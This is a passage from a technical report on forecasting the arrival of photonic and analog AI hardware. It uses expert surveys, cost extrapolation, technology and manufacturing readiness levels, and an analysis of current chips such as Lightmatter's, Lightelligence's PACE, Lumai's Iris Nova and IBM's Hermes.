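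A report by the company Project Eleven (2026) on the quantum threat to blockchains puts the arrival of a code-breaking machine in 2033, with an optimistic scenario of 2030 and a pessimistic one of 2042. The main date is earlier than the 2025 survey implies, since even the survey's high average puts the probability of such a machine within ten years at only 49%. Project Eleven's range allows for nine years of delay but only three years of early arrival.

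### Predictions whose dates have passed

In December 2019, *73% of Cybersecurity Professionals Expect Quantum Computing to Crack Today's Encryption* (Inside Quantum Technology, 2019) reported on a survey of 305 senior security professionals, almost three-quarters of whom expected quantum computers to crack current encryption within five years. It also noted that specialists thought such machines were at least ten years away. In December 2024, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) described quantum processors as still far from cracking current encryption. The security professionals were wrong, and the specialists have been right so far. Expertise in security was evidently a poor substitute for expertise in quantum computing when predicting how fast the technology would advance.

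Another forecast from about the same time was right. RAND's *Future Quantum Computers May Pose Threat to Today's Most-Secure Communications* (2020) predicted that standards for encryption that resists quantum computers would appear within five years. By December 2024, the US standards agency, NIST, had published its first algorithms. This was much easier to predict, because NIST was already working on the standards and could decide when they were good enough to publish. For the same reason, a company's forecast that it will announce a chip should get more trust than its forecast that customers will buy a tenth of their computing capacity from it.

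In 2011, the ITRS estimated that carbon-based electronics would take five to ten years. That period ended in 2021, and in 2023 IEEE still treated uniform nanotubes as a long-term research problem. The ITRS's forecast for memory was more accurate, as magnetic and resistive types both went on sale.

### The workshop vote of 2014

The ITRS's experts last broadly assessed emerging devices in August 2014, at two workshops in Albuquerque. According to IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2023 Update Beyond CMOS* (2023), they assessed nine memory devices and fourteen logic devices, then voted on which were the most promising and which needed more resources.

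Most of the memory votes went to three devices, in this order: spin-transfer-torque memory (STT-RAM), which stores a bit in the direction of a tiny magnet; resistive memory, which stores it by changing the resistance of a thin layer; and phase-change memory, which switches a material between crystalline and disordered states. The leading logic devices were carbon nanomaterial transistors (mainly nanotubes), tunnelling transistors and nanowire transistors, in which current flows through a very thin semiconductor wire.

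Nobody had to give a date, so the vote can only be scored on which devices succeeded.

| Top choice in 2014 | State in 2026 | New way of computing? |
|---|---|---|
| STT-RAM | On sale, including as memory built into other chips | No |
| Resistive memory | On sale, mostly as small memories built into other chips | Only in analog arrays, which are not its main use |
| Phase-change memory | Intel sold it as Optane, then discontinued the product | Only in analog arrays |
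| Carbon nanomaterial transistor | Still in research | No |
| Tunnelling transistor | Still in research | No |
| Nanowire transistor | A close relative, with flat sheets instead of wires, is in the most advanced chips | No |

All three memories reached the market, although the best-known product based on one of them was later discontinued. Among the logic devices, only the nanowire transistor succeeded, in modified form as the sheet transistor, which is a CMOS transistor with a better gate. It was also the closest to what chipmakers already made. Nanotube and tunnelling transistors could also have served in ordinary digital logic, but nanotube transistors needed a new material and tunnelling transistors needed a different way of switching. The experts picked memories well but did poorly with transistors that differed greatly from the existing one.

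The successes were all extensions of CMOS or memories that work alongside it. None of them won a large market share for a new way of computing. The sample is only six devices, and most of the candidates were switches and memory cells, so the vote is weak evidence of whether the same experts would have judged a photonic processor correctly. It does suggest that "promising" devices tend to reach the market first in roles that require the fewest changes elsewhere.

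The votes on resources measured which devices experts thought should get more investment, not which ones they expected to succeed. An expert can vote for more funding because a device still needs a lot of development. STT-RAM ranked near the bottom because companies were already investing heavily in it. The top logic choices were the piezotronic transistor (controlled by mechanical strain), the negative-capacitance transistor (which aims to switch at a lower voltage) and transistors with channels only a few atoms thick.

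### Extrapolating from past costs

Forecasters can extend a trend instead of relying on experts' opinions. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested how well this works. They modeled a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a steady amount (the drift) plus a random shock with a permanent effect. Their forecast extends the average change of recent years.

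If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error of such a forecast is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and K is the typical size of a yearly shock, also estimated from past data. The error grows because shocks accumulate, which gives the τ term, and because any mistake in the estimated trend repeats every year, which gives the τ²/m term. The τ²/m term dominates over long periods.

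With five past changes, the squared error is 2.4K² one year ahead and 60K² ten years ahead, so the typical error grows fivefold. Using 16 past changes instead of five cuts the typical ten-year error by about 44%.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method by making forecasts from various past dates and comparing them with what happened. They began with cost data for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each using only five past changes. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted, apparently because good and bad years each tend to come in runs. When they added a parameter for this effect and chose its value to match the observed errors, the formula fit closely at almost every horizon.

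Extrapolation's great advantage is that its error has been measured. Forecasters, by contrast, underestimated the cost of US nuclear power by a factor of about three for several decades. Farmer and Lafond suggest that experts may share the same information, follow one another or have money at stake. They still recommend expert opinion alongside extrapolation.

Their sample makes forecasting look easier than it is, though. They dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, and a forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. The sample also includes only technologies that survived long enough for somebody to record their costs, which excludes computing devices that never reached the market and so had no prices to record.

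Farmer and Lafond also show how to calculate the chance that one technology will become cheaper than another. Suppose a new chip costs three times as much as a GPU for the same work, and that the ratio is shrinking by about 10% a year. The trend lines cross after 11 years. Give each technology ten past yearly changes and shocks of 0.3 a year in the logarithm of its cost, about the same as laser diodes in their data. The chance that the new chip is cheaper is then

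Φ(d/σ)

where d is its expected cost advantage in logarithms, σ is the uncertainty in that advantage and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With their correction for runs of good and bad years, this gives about 1% after one year, 35% after five, 50% after 11 and still only 58% after 20. The crossing date looks precise, but the uncertainty around it covers most of a career. If the two technologies share factories and materials, some shocks will affect both, and the uncertainty will be smaller.

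This method needs a price history, which most alternative AI hardware does not have. The error formula only works with at least four yearly price changes (m > 3), so a photonic processor would need at least five years of comparable prices before anyone could apply the formula to it. Until then, extrapolation can estimate future GPU prices, which alternative hardware would have to beat, but not when it will beat them.

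Under Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on this law with forecasts based on time, and found that in the vast majority of cases their errors had the same sign and a similar size. Agreement between the two methods on a date is therefore weak confirmation. Forecasting with Wright's law also requires data on past production and a forecast of future production.

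### When dates turn out too late

Past forecasts have not all been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond found no statistically significant bias in either direction for forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Over longer periods, progress seemed slightly slower than predicted, but they had far less data. Experts who add years to every forecast would therefore risk predicting too late a date for technologies that have already been improving steadily.

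Forecasts about CMOS have been too gloomy. The 2023 edition of the IRDS put the expected end of conventional shrinking about three years later than the 2017 edition did, although the two define the end slightly differently. Such forecasts make alternatives look closer than they are, because the alternatives will have to compete with better CMOS chips than predicted.

Quantum computing offers an example in the other direction. PostQuantum reports that in 2019 researchers thought breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. In May 2025 Craig Gidney published a method that needs fewer than a million, and a later design reduced the number to under 100,000 on aggressive assumptions. If the number of qubits in the best machines doubled every year, the 20-fold reduction from 20 million to one million would bring the date forward by more than four years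 without any faster progress in hardware.

Several of the later results appeared after the 2025 survey had closed. Ivezic concludes that planners should follow measured capabilities instead of relying on yearly opinions. He promotes his own benchmark for this, but the timing of the results supports his point. However, the lower qubit counts come from calculations, not working machines, and the smallest estimates assume that hardware will perform as its designers hope. AI could see a similar surprise if someone found an algorithm that tolerated analog noise or needed far fewer conversions between light and electronics. A forecast based only on device progress would then predict too late a date.

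## Readiness scales for technology and manufacturing

Another way to forecast is to start from how mature a technology already is. Government agencies developed two scales to measure this, originally for spacecraft and weapons. NASA's technology readiness levels (TRLs), introduced in the 1980s, run from 1 to 9 and measure how fully engineers have demonstrated that a technology works. The US Department of Defense uses manufacturing readiness levels (MRLs), from 1 to 10, to measure how ready a manufacturer is to produce it. MITRE (2025), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, simplifies the MRL to whether a manufacturer can produce the technology at the relevant cost, scale and schedule.

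The table below shortens the definitions in NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* and the US Department of Defense's *Manufacturing Readiness Level Definitions*. The chip column adapts these definitions to AI hardware, which neither agency wrote them for.

| Level | Technology readiness | The same TRL for an AI chip | Manufacturing readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published basic principles | A physical effect that could do arithmetic | Basic implications for manufacturing |
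| 2 | A concept and a possible use | A proposed device, on paper | Paper studies of materials and processes |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function | A single device working in a laboratory | Laboratory experiments on how to make it |
| 4 | Components working in a laboratory | An array of devices multiplying a small matrix | Ability to make demonstrators in a laboratory |
| 5 | Components working in a realistic setting | An integrated chip with its converters, on realistic data | Prototype components from a production-relevant environment |
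| 6 | A high-fidelity prototype in a realistic setting | A board running a real model | Prototype systems from a production-relevant environment |
| 7 | A prototype in its operational setting | A pilot in a customer's data centre | Products from a production-representative environment |
| 8 | The final product, tested and qualified | The final version, past the customer's acceptance tests | A working pilot line, ready for low-rate production |
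| 9 | Success in actual use | Regular service in a customer's data centre | Successful low-rate production |
| 10 | (no such level) | (no such level) | Full-rate production: routine supply |

A production-relevant environment has some of the equipment, staff and processes of a real factory and relies as little as possible on a laboratory. A production-representative environment does not rely on a laboratory at all. A pilot line has everything that low-rate production needs.

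Electronics companies use similar scales. Level 9 in iNEMI's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, part of an electronics industry roadmap, is nearly the same as NASA's, with "end-use proven" in place of "flight proven". The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2010 that leading commercial firms judge manufacturing by many of the same criteria as the MRLs.

NASA may build only one copy of a spacecraft, so a single successful mission is enough for TRL 9. The Department of Defense buys many copies of most things, and it reserves MRL 10 for full-rate production that meets targets for cost and quality. It also requires a minimum TRL for most of the higher MRLs: TRL 6 for MRL 6, TRL 7 for MRL 8 and TRL 9 for MRL 9. A high MRL therefore implies a high TRL, but a company can reach TRL 9 without knowing how to mass-produce its product.

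### A photonic accelerator built by hand

Suppose a start-up installs twenty photonic accelerators in a customer's rack, where they run a language model for three months at the promised speed. The accelerators are prototypes working in their operational setting, so they are at TRL 7. But they are at MRL 4 at best, because technicians built every unit in the company's laboratory, aligning the optical fibres under a microscope, and nobody recorded how many chips failed before twenty units worked.

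If each unit takes one technician a week, 50 technicians can make about 2,500 a year. If each unit does the work of one H100, supplying a tenth of new AI compute at the late-2025 rate would take about 1.8 million units a year, and so 36,000 technicians. The company also hasn't measured its yield, so it can't tell a foundry how much capacity to reserve or a customer what the chip will cost. If a wafer holds 60 chips, a 5% yield gives 3 good ones and a 60% yield gives 36, so the company might need 600,000 wafers a year or only 50,000.

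Routine supply starts only when both the design and the production line are ready. If the final design needs one more year and the production line needs five, supply is at least five years away, not the three years that averaging would give, and finishing the design six months early wouldn't bring supply forward. Even five years may be too optimistic, because machines probably can't assemble a package designed for human hands, so the company would probably need a new one. The new package might lose more light, and then the engineers would have to retest the accuracy of the whole system. GAO's *TRA Guide*, a manual for technology readiness assessments, lists a changed manufacturing process as one way a proven technology can become a new application.

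The low MRL would delay meeting the 10% yardstick and running any frontier training that needed thousands of identical chips, but it would not delay paid use in inference if the customer agreed to buy hand-built units.

### Software, cost and demand

NASA's levels cover software, but only the software for one product with one job. By TRL 8, for example, engineers must have debugged and documented all of it. The start-up could pass its pilot with code that its engineers had tuned by hand for a single language model. Its next customer will want to run other models, including some that do not exist yet, and no TRL measures how much work that would take.

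The MRLs cover cost, but only against the manufacturer's own targets. Those targets appear at MRL 4, and production must meet them at MRL 10. A photonic chip could meet a price target set in 2026 and still cost too much to compete with the GPUs on sale in 2030. Cost can rule out even a finished technology. GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) describes how Ford developed a night-vision system to TRL 8, but the Jaguar team rejected it as too expensive.

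Neither scale measures demand. Ford's engineers worked on in-car voice controls for about ten years before the company decided in 1993 to pursue them as a strategic technology. According to GAO, fast processors and cheap memory had become available by then, and customers wanted more functions with less distraction from driving. Tracking only the TRL would not have revealed either change.

### Evidence that the scores predict delays

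Much of the case for readiness levels comes from a 1999 GAO report. GAO asked the managers of 23 technologies from commercial firms and weapon programmes what TRL each technology had when it entered product development. Products whose key technologies started at TRL 6 to 8 met their targets for cost, schedule and performance, or were on course to meet them. Weapon programmes that accepted technologies at TRL 5 or below had large overruns.

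GAO reported technology readiness and cost and schedule growth for four products. The Comanche helicopter started with two technologies at TRL 5 and three at TRL 3, and its costs had grown by 101% and its schedule by 120%. An anti-armour munition with technologies at TRL 2 and 3 had exceeded its planned cost by 88% and its schedule by 62%. A Hughes satellite with solar cells at TRL 6 and a Ford Jaguar with two technologies at TRL 8 had no overruns.

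Both of the late products were weapons, though, and both of the on-time ones came from commercial firms that GAO had chosen for their success at developing products quickly. The managers also scored their technologies in hindsight, when many of them knew how the project had gone. GAO says that changes in scope and funding also hurt the Comanche. But two military programmes that matured their key technologies first, a submarine and an amphibious vehicle, had stayed within 15% of their estimates, which suggests that the pattern isn't only a difference between military and commercial projects.

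Later GAO figures are consistent with this. In 2007 GAO reported that costs had risen by 32.3% in programmes that began development with immature technologies, and by 2.6% in those that began with mature ones. Only 16% of the systems had fully mature technologies at the start, so the 2.6% probably comes from a small group. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020) compared 21 programmes and found schedule growth of 13.3% in those that tested an integrated prototype before settling the detailed design, against 43.2% in the rest. Easier projects can build prototypes sooner, so some of that gap may be due to their lower difficulty rather than to testing.

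Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, measured the effect level by level. They had data on 28 NASA programmes, and they defined slippage as

(actual duration − first estimate) / first estimate

so a programme that planned to take four years and took six slipped by 50%. The right-hand column applies their averages to an invented three-year plan.

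| TRL at the start | Average slippage | How long a three-year plan would take |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 5.3 years |
| 5 | 57% | 4.7 years |
| 6 | 20% | 3.6 years |
| 7 | 19% | 3.6 years |
| 8 | 7% | 3.2 years |

They fitted a curve to these averages:

average slippage = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × TRL)

On this curve, each extra level cuts the expected slippage by about 43%. The R² is 0.94, but the curve was fitted to only five averages, each from about six programmes, and individual programmes varied far more. At every level, at least one programme finished almost exactly on time, while the fitted worst case at TRL 4 was a slippage of about 210%.

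Because of this spread, Dubos and colleagues recommend planning with a probability of delay instead of a single date. They assume that slippage follows a normal distribution, though they admit they have too little data to establish this. Under that assumption, a programme that starts at TRL 6 must add 43% to its first schedule estimate to have an 80% chance of finishing on time. Their formulas give 132% for TRL 4. A start-up at that level, with a working array and a three-year plan, would need to allow about seven years.

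These percentages are a reasonable first correction to a chip company's promised date, but they probably understate the delay. NASA had already decided to pay for these spacecraft, whereas a chip start-up may run out of money. The percentages also exclude programmes that never finish, because slippage can only be calculated from a final duration. An extreme example is the US Army's Future Combat Systems, which was cancelled in 2011. GAO found that 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature after five years and $12 billion. The method can only correct a date that somebody has already given, and a TRL without a plan does not provide one.

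Setting a deadline does not seem to make technologies mature faster. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) looked at a rapid route that the Department of Defense intends programmes to complete within five years. Of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technologies. Nine with several such technologies made only limited progress in maturing them.

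### Problems with the scores, and some remedies

People who score their own technology have a reason to be generous, and the definitions are loose enough to allow it. In an example from GAO's 1999 report, an aircraft radio reaches TRL 5 when engineers wire hand-built parts together on plywood and test them. NASA's table puts this kind of rough assembly, tested in a laboratory, at TRL 4. Dubos and colleagues found an average slippage of 78% at TRL 4 and 57% at TRL 5.

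The usual remedy is an independent assessment. US law requires one before a major weapon programme enters full development. In 2019, for instance, a separate Navy team checked two contractors' assessments of their own radar jammer prototypes. A start-up that sells AI chips faces no such requirement, but outsiders can hold it to NASA's exit criteria. For TRL 4 to 7, these require documented test results that agree with earlier predictions, so a video of a chip running a chatbot is not enough.

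The steps are also unequal. The Department of Defense calls its numbers a "non-linear ordinal scale", meaning that they rank stages but don't measure the distance between them. A new type of periscope on the submarine in GAO's sample went from TRL 5 in 1991 to TRL 9 after sea trials in 1992 and 1993, while Ford's voice controls took about ten years to reach TRL 8. Nobody can convert "two levels to go" into years without knowing what work remains.

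Some agencies therefore add a separate estimate of difficulty. In Advancement Degree of Difficulty, engineers list the work needed to reach the next level and estimate its cost, how long it will take and the chance that it can't be done. These estimates are much closer to what a forecaster needs, but they have the same weaknesses as other expert predictions.

A system can be less ready than its parts suggest. Suppose an accelerator needs five new components, each equally likely to be ready at any time between one and three years from now. Each takes two years on average, but if they are independent, the last takes about 2.7 years on average, and only then can engineers begin to test the whole system. Dubos and Saleh later treated a spacecraft this way, as a portfolio of instruments whose number and mix of TRLs affect the delivery date. The earlier study of 28 programmes used a cost-weighted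 average TRL, rounded down, so a cheap but essential part could have a low TRL and barely affect the score. In a photonic accelerator, that part might be the laser.

NASA has engineers assess components, subsystems and the whole system separately. Others use integration readiness levels, which score each connection between components, such as the one between an optical mesh and its converters. System readiness levels then combine these scores with the technology readiness levels (TRLs), but the usual formulas multiply and average the numbers as if the steps between levels were equal. It is safer to report the lowest score and name the component or connection it belongs to.

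## Current tests of photonic, analog and neuromorphic hardware

Photonic, analog in-memory and neuromorphic processors are closer to the market than the other alternatives, and engineers have run neural networks on all three. Most results come from the people who built the hardware. Some are measurements, and others are simulation results or targets for unbuilt products.

### Two photonic processors from industry

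In April 2025, *Nature* published papers on photonic processors from two companies, Lightmatter and Lightelligence. Lightmatter's paper is the better evidence for AI because its processor ran complete neural networks. According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, the package holds six chips with about a million photonic components and 50 billion transistors. It ran ResNet (an image classifier), BERT (an early language model) and a program that plays Atari games, all without modification. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small ResNet on this hardware reached 97.8% of the accuracy achieved with 32-bit digital arithmetic. Liu, Hua and colleagues work for Lightelligence, a competitor, so they had no incentive to overstate Lightmatter's results.

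Physics World reports that the processor has four photonic cores, each multiplying by a 128-by-128 matrix. Together they perform 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, using 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light. This is probably a peak rate, since four such cores would reach it if every multiplier were in use on every tick of a 500-megahertz clock. At that rate, the processor performs about 0.8 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS/W). Nvidia rates its B200 at about 1,000 watts, which gives about 2.25 TOPS/W at 16 bits. The photonic processor used almost three times as much energy per operation.

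Light also did less of the computing than the term "photonic" suggests. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) describes a hybrid in which light distributes the inputs, while electronic circuits apply the weights and add up the products. Lightmatter also had to add circuits to stabilise each photonic component, because small temperature changes alter how the components behave. Lightmatter's account gives no product date, and the company now concentrates on optical links between chips.

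Lightelligence's processor, PACE, multiplies by a 64-by-64 matrix. Hua, Divita and colleagues report in *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (2025) that it has more than 16,000 photonic components, runs at up to 1 gigahertz and completes a cycle in as little as 3 nanoseconds. They tested it on Ising problems, where each step towards a solution depends on the one before, so the speed of each small multiplication matters more than the total amount of arithmetic. Liu and colleagues say PACE solved such problems about a hundred times faster than commercial GPUs.

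That advantage would not carry over to language models. At 1 gigahertz, a 64-by-64 multiplier performs about 8 trillion operations a second, less than 0.4% of a B200's peak rate. Electronics probably also account for most of the 3 nanoseconds. Lightelligence's *Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine*, which describes a version with about 12,000 components, reports a delay of only 150 picoseconds for the optical multiplication, a twentieth of that time.

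Lightelligence's earlier plans help in judging the dates that companies announce. New Electronics' *Lightelligence demos optical computing platform* reported that the company would pilot an AI accelerator with leading finance and cloud companies in 2022. In 2026, Liu and colleagues still listed yield, packaging and long-term control of precision as problems to solve before photonic accelerators could compete commercially.

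### How conversion uses up the gain

Because AI systems store their data as digital numbers in electronic memory, each value has to make a round trip:

1. A digital-to-analog converter turns the number into a voltage.
2. A modulator uses the voltage to set the brightness of a beam.
3. The optical circuit multiplies the inputs by the weights and adds up the results.
4. A photodetector turns the light that comes out into a small current.
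5. An amplifier turns the current into a larger voltage.
6. An analog-to-digital converter turns the voltage back into a number.

A converter's energy per value is roughly

E × 2ᵇ

where b is the number of bits and E is a constant that depends on the circuit. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues take E to be about 15 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) for both converters at a billion values a second. At 8 bits, that is 15 × 256, or about 3.8 picojoules. The table applies their assumptions at two speeds.

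| Energy per value, in picojoules | 1 billion values a second | 10 billion values a second |
|---|---|---|
| Digital-to-analog converter | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Amplifier | 30 | 3 |
| Analog-to-digital converter | 3.8 | 12.8 |
| Total | about 38 | about 20 |

A multiplier with N inputs and N outputs performs 2N² operations per cycle but needs only N conversions in each direction. At the faster speed, conversion and amplification therefore use about 20N/2N², or 10/N, picojoules per operation. With N = 64, that is about 0.16 picojoules, which would limit the processor to about 6.4 TOPS/W even if the optics and lasers used no energy.

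A larger matrix spreads each conversion over more arithmetic, but it also requires a larger optical mesh, which loses more light. In an N-by-N interferometer mesh, light passes through as many as N + 1 splitters and loses about 5% of its power in each. About 3% of the light would survive a 64-by-64 mesh and 0.1% a 128-by-128 mesh, not counting the division of the light among the outputs. The laser has to emit more light to compensate, and a laser mounted on a silicon chip turns only about 9% of its electricity into light.

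Other designs have different limits. A passive N-by-N crossbar sends every input to every output through a grid of light paths, and the fraction of an input's light that reaches any one output falls as 1/N². By the case study's formulas, a 100-by-100 crossbar running at 10 billion values a second needs about 320 milliwatts of laser light per input, but on-chip lasers typically deliver less than 100. Microring designs give each input its own wavelength and filter the light with tiny rings. A hundred inputs at that speed would need about 10 terahertz of optical bandwidth, but typical rings offer about 1 and the whole wavelength band in use spans only 4.

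With these limits included, Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 15 TOPS/W for microrings, 10 for interferometer meshes and 0.4 for passive crossbars. They compared these simulated ceilings with the 9.76 TOPS/W measured on IBM's Hermes, an analog in-memory chip. Several of them work at IBM, but their assumptions mostly favor photonics. For example, they treat the passive optical routing as ideal and leave out the energy needed to fetch weights from memory.

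Each extra bit of precision doubles the energy a converter uses, so going from 8 bits to 12 multiplies it by 16. Noise also makes the extra bits harder to use. In *Noise in analog programmable-photonic computation*, López-March, Macho-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) trace the noise mainly to fluctuations in the laser, the random arrival of photons and heat in the receiver. In the case study, matching digital arithmetic with 4-bit weights requires a signal about 44 times as large as the noise.

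Designers can get finer resolution from an 8-bit converter by ignoring values that almost never occur. Suppose a core adds up 128 products, each between −1 and 1. The sum could be anywhere from −128 to 128, but if the inputs and weights are random and evenly spread, it nearly always falls between about −12 and 12. Amplifying the signal so that the converter covers only this smaller range makes its steps about 11 times finer, but cuts off a few extreme values. Lightmatter used amplification in this way, along with a number format in which each block of values shares a scale factor. Devices have also become more precise. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (Xiang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a review of laboratory work, lists microring weights with about 5 bits of precision in 2017, 7 in 2020 and 9 in 2022.

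Language models add another problem because the matrix keeps changing. If a chip converts an 8-bit weight and uses it for only one token, the conversion alone takes about 2 picojoules per operation, which limits efficiency to about 0.5 TOPS/W. Over a thousand tokens, the conversion energy per operation becomes almost negligible. Photonic multipliers of this kind therefore suit prefill much better than decode for a single user.

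Attention, the step in which a language model compares tokens with one another, is even harder because both matrices being multiplied depend on the text. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026) explain in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* that an interferometer mesh can't be reprogrammed fast enough. An ordinary processor can take about 1.5 milliseconds to calculate the settings for a 12-by-12 matrix, enough time for a 5-gigahertz photonic core to complete 7.5 million cycles.

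Zhu and colleagues simulated three types of photonic processor with 8-by-8 cores and 8-bit precision. The simulations included converters, lasers and memory. Conversion and modulation used the most energy, but one design, a crossbar that encodes both matrices with fast modulators, was more energy-efficient than the B200.

This is the most encouraging result for photonics, but it needs some discounting because Zhu also led the design of the crossbar and nobody has built the simulated system. The case study found crossbars the least efficient option, whereas Zhu and colleagues found one to be the best. The two studies made different assumptions and examined different crossbars. Only Zhu's crossbar changes both matrices quickly and spreads the sums over time to reduce the number of conversions. Outperforming a GPU in simulation is good evidence that a design is worth building, but it is weak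 evidence for when the hardware will be available.

### Photonic servers for language models

Lumai, which grew out of research at the University of Oxford, has given the demonstration closest to commercial AI. Lumai (2026) announced in April that its Iris Nova server runs Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights in real time. A digital processor handles control and software, while an optical engine performs the core mathematical operations. The engine sends light through a three-dimensional volume instead of along channels on a flat chip, which makes very large matrices easier to process.

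Running a 70-billion-weight model is a big step up from the networks that Lightmatter used, but it provides little information about efficiency. Lumai claims "up to 90% lower energy consumption" than conventional architectures, but this is not an independent measurement. To save 90% of a server's energy, the optical engine must take over work that used at least 90% of it. That might be possible in prefill, but decode would also require a different memory system because fetching weights and stored context dominates its energy use. Lumai recommends the server for "compute-bound" work, particularly prefill.

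Customers can evaluate Iris Nova now, but evaluation units do not count as paid use in data-centre inference. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, may provide an outside test. Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology* reports that ARIA will install Lumai's hardware in its own laboratory. The most useful result would be the whole server's electricity use per token, measured separately for prefill and decode and compared with that of a current GPU doing the same work.

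Lumai plans two more servers, Aura and Tetra. AI Usage Global, a secondary source, reports that Tetra's target is a billion billion operations per second within 10 kilowatts by 2029, which is 100 TOPS/W, or 0.01 picojoules per operation. Given the converter figures above, a machine would need a matrix about 1,000 values wide to reach that target, even if its light and memory access used no energy. Lumai's three-dimensional optics make that width more plausible than on a flat chip, but Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues warn that such systems are harder to manufacture in quantity.

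| Hardware | TOPS/W | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter's processor | 0.8 | Company's rate and power figures for a working processor |
| IBM's Hermes | 9.76 | Measured on a chip |
| Microrings | Up to 15 | Simulated |
| Interferometer meshes | Up to 10 | Simulated |
| Passive crossbars | Up to 0.4 | Simulated |
| Lumai's Iris Tetra | 100 | Target for 2029 |
| Nvidia's B200, at 8 bits | About 4.5 | Manufacturer's peak rate and rated power |

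The rows are only roughly comparable. The B200's power figure includes its memory, for example, while the figures for Hermes and the simulated circuits cover only the computing hardware.

Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+* reports that in November 2026 the German company Q.ANT showed a new version of its photonic processor performing Fourier transforms for a language model. A Fourier transform separates a signal into its frequencies. It always uses the same coefficients, so the processor never has to load new ones, which avoids one of the main sources of overhead in optical computing. But ordinary language models use nearly all of their arithmetic for learned weights and attention. The processor can take over most of a model's arithmetic only if developers adopt models built around Fourier transforms, and the leading developers have so far had little reason to do so.

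University systems are still much smaller. In *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) fitted a photonic processor into a standard rack and controlled it from PyTorch, the most common software for neural networks. Its optical core has nine inputs and three outputs, enough for 27 weights at a time. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, by Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a single machine intended for both kinds of task.

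This reference rates photonic computing for data-centre inference at TRL 6 and MRL 4. Iris Nova is a complete prototype running a real model, which fits TRL 6, although NASA's exit criteria would also require documented test results. A successful pilot in a customer's data centre would bring the technology to TRL 7. The manufacturing score is less certain. Lightmatter's and Lightelligence's chips alone might merit MRL 5, because both companies used manufacturing and packaging methods meant for commercial production. The score is lower because it covers the complete system, and no company has shown a yield for one or a repeatable way to assemble the optics in large numbers.

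### Analog in-memory computing

IBM's Hermes is one of the best-documented analog chips. It stores weights as the conductance of phase-change memory cells, in 64 cores of 256 by 256 weights each. Unlike Lightmatter's processor, it does the main computation with unconventional hardware, multiplying and adding in the memory itself. Digital circuits on the same chip handle the steps between layers.

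The 9.76 TOPS/W in the table is for a fast but less precise way of reading the cells. In 2023, IBM's researchers also reported 2.48 TOPS/W for a more precise method. Higher precision takes more energy per operation for much the same reason as in photonics, because Hermes also has to convert its inputs and outputs. But it needs no lasers or modulators, and its 256-by-256 cores spread each conversion over more multiplications than PACE can.

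The stored weights are a problem of their own. Writing a phase-change cell never produces exactly the intended conductance, and reading it adds noise. The conductance also drifts downwards as the disordered material in the cell settles, roughly according to

G(t) = G₀ × (t/t₀)^(−ν)

where G₀ is the conductance at time t₀ after writing and ν sets the speed of the drift. If ν is 0.05, a cell loses about half of its conductance between the first minute and the end of the first year. A chip can correct the average loss by scaling up its outputs. It can't correct the differences between cells in this way, so the weights slowly become less accurate relative to one another.

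Training can make a network more tolerant of these errors. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues ran an image classifier with its first layer on a photonic multiplier and its deeper layers on Hermes. After training that accounted for the hardware's flaws, the classifier labeled 97.7% of images correctly, about one percentage point below the digital version.

Language models are harder to run on analog hardware. In *Analog Foundation Models* (2025), Büchel and colleagues, most of them at IBM, report that off-the-shelf models on analog hardware perform worse than digital models with 4-bit weights. They retrained two small models, with about 1 billion and 4 billion weights, to cope with noise and limited precision. Both then performed about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs. However, the noise was simulated, and a frontier developer would have to retrain its model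 for the hardware. Digital chips can also use 4-bit weights, so analog hardware would have to use less energy or cost less to offer an advantage.

Capacity is a bigger obstacle to frontier use. Hermes holds about 4.2 million weights, so a model with 70 billion would need almost 17,000 chips. A GPU can load one layer after another into the same multipliers, but an analog chip that did this would lose much of its advantage. It saves energy by leaving the weights in place, and rewriting phase-change memory is slow and eventually wears it out. A commercial system would need far denser arrays, perhaps stacked in many layers.

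EnCharge AI, an American company, avoids drifting conductances by storing the weights in ordinary digital memory cells. Its chips add up electric charge on small metal capacitors, whose size a factory can control accurately. That should make the chips easier to manufacture, but digital memory cells take up more room than phase-change cells, so large models are no easier to fit. The first chip EnCharge announced is for laptops and workstations, not data centres.

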